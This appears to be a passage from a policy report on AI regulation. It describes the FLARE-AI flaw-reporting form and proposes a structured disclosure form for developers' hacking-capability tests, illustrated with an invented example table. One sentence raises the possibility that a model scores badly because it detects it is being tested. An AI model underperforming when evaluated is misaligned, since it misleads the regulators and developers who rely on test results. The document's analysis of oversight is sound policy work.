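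The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Early yes-or-no questions, such as whether harm has already happened, determine which fields appear next. Many questions combine a list of options with space for an explanation. Some fields have an "unknown" option because security researchers asked for it, though they did not want the design to encourage people to choose it. The finished report can go to several developers and agencies at once.

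The experts tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the points that confused them. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up repairs. They also say it is not a tool for complying with regulations, and that some recipients will still need to ask follow-up questions.

A regulator can ask for more information than FLARE-AI collects, because a company with a legal duty to answer cannot close the page when it loses patience, as a volunteer can. But conditional questions and explicit options for missing information would work just as well on a compulsory form.

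### One vague question, rewritten

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to "describe your safety testing". The developer can truthfully reply that internal and outside experts rigorously test every model. To learn more, the regulator could ask about one danger at a time, starting with definitions. For hacking, they might be:

- **Test:** any planned attempt to measure whether the model can break into a computer system without permission, including attempts that the company abandoned.
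- **Model:** one specific version, whether customers or only staff can use it.
- **Period:** 1 July to 30 September 2026.

The developer would then fill in these fields for each model. The answers are invented.

| Field | What the developer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, who can use it, and when staff began using it for ordinary work | Version 4.1, staff only, 3 August |
| Number of tests | How many it started and how many it finished | 9 started, 6 finished |
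| Testers | Staff, paid outsiders or government, with dates | Staff, 10–21 August |
| Conditions of each finished test | Tools, time allowed, and whether safeguards were on | Standard hacking tools, 8 hours, safeguards off |
| Result of each finished test | Attempts and successes | 40 attempts, 14 successes |
| Danger threshold | The result that would require action, and when the company set it | 20 successes in 40 attempts, set on 1 June |
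| Safeguards | Harmful requests tried, and how many got through | Not done, planned for October |
| Changes | What the company changed because of the results, and when | None |

A developer that cannot fill in a field must choose one of three options:

- **Not done:** it gives the reason and says whether it plans to do the work.
- **Not known:** it names whoever is likely to know, such as the supplier of the underlying model.
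- **Confidential:** it still gives the regulator the full answer, on a separate sheet, and writes a summary for the public.

The regulator would have ten working days to send the developer a list of missing, vague or contradictory answers. The developer would have ten more days to reply, and the regulator would then publish a list of the fields that remained incomplete. X Corp's case suggests that a follow-up round is worthwhile, since the company supplied its missing answers within a month of receiving eSafety's list.

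In the example, staff used the model for a week before anyone tested whether it could hack, and the company abandoned three tests. The official would want to know why. Neither fact would have appeared in an answer to the original question.

This version makes it hard to give most of the kinds of incomplete answer that companies gave governments. A developer can't leave a field blank without explanation, substitute a link, choose its own definition, report on a different period or offer general praise for its own testing where a number is required. The answers also distinguish a company that doesn't have the information from one that refuses to give it. The number of tests started shows how many results are missing, which makes it harder to report only the best ones. However, a developer could still count 40 separate experiments as one test unless the definition ruled that out.

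The form cannot make a developer tell the truth or look for dangers it would rather not find, so a company could avoid investigating a danger and tick "not known". A model might have scored badly because the testers were unskilled, or because it detected that it was being tested. The form also misses any danger that the regulator didn't think to ask about. Scores are not comparable between companies if one allowed eight hours and another two days. To fix that, the regulator would have to prescribe the test and keep the tasks secret, so that nobody could train a model on them.

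### What a better form costs

The example has eight fields. A developer that completed them for five models and four dangers would fill in 160 fields each quarter, and more if it ran several tests. Belfield argues that this kind of work costs little compared with training a frontier model, and that companies already hold most of the information. Charnock and colleagues did not study the costs, but expect most of them to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up its procedures.

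Neither argument helps a firm with seven employees, such as the AI companion service Nomi. A regulator could reserve the full form for large developers and let a company that builds on someone else's model answer only for its own product. It could also agree on one form with other regulators, so that a company didn't have to describe the same tests differently for California, New York and Brussels. If the form had to be machine-readable, small developers might need help with the software, since Longpre and colleagues warn that such systems can favour organisations with more resources.

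Leaks are a more serious danger. A regulator that collected every developer's safeguard failures would have an archive that criminals and foreign spies would want to steal. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a regulator that wants to compare this year's answers with last year's has to keep them. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different material to different agencies, such as biological findings to biosecurity officials. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. Both measures limit what a thief could take, but they also make it harder for any one official to see all the information.

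Developers will also learn to tailor their answers to the form. For example, a developer could run a single easy test to avoid ticking "not done". The fields for tools and time would expose a crude attempt, and an auditor free to choose other methods might catch a subtler one. Changing the questions each year would make it harder for companies to prepare, but would also make their answers harder to compare over time, as happened when the Foundation Model Transparency Index replaced most of its questions. The regulator could keep a small core of questions fixed and change the rest.
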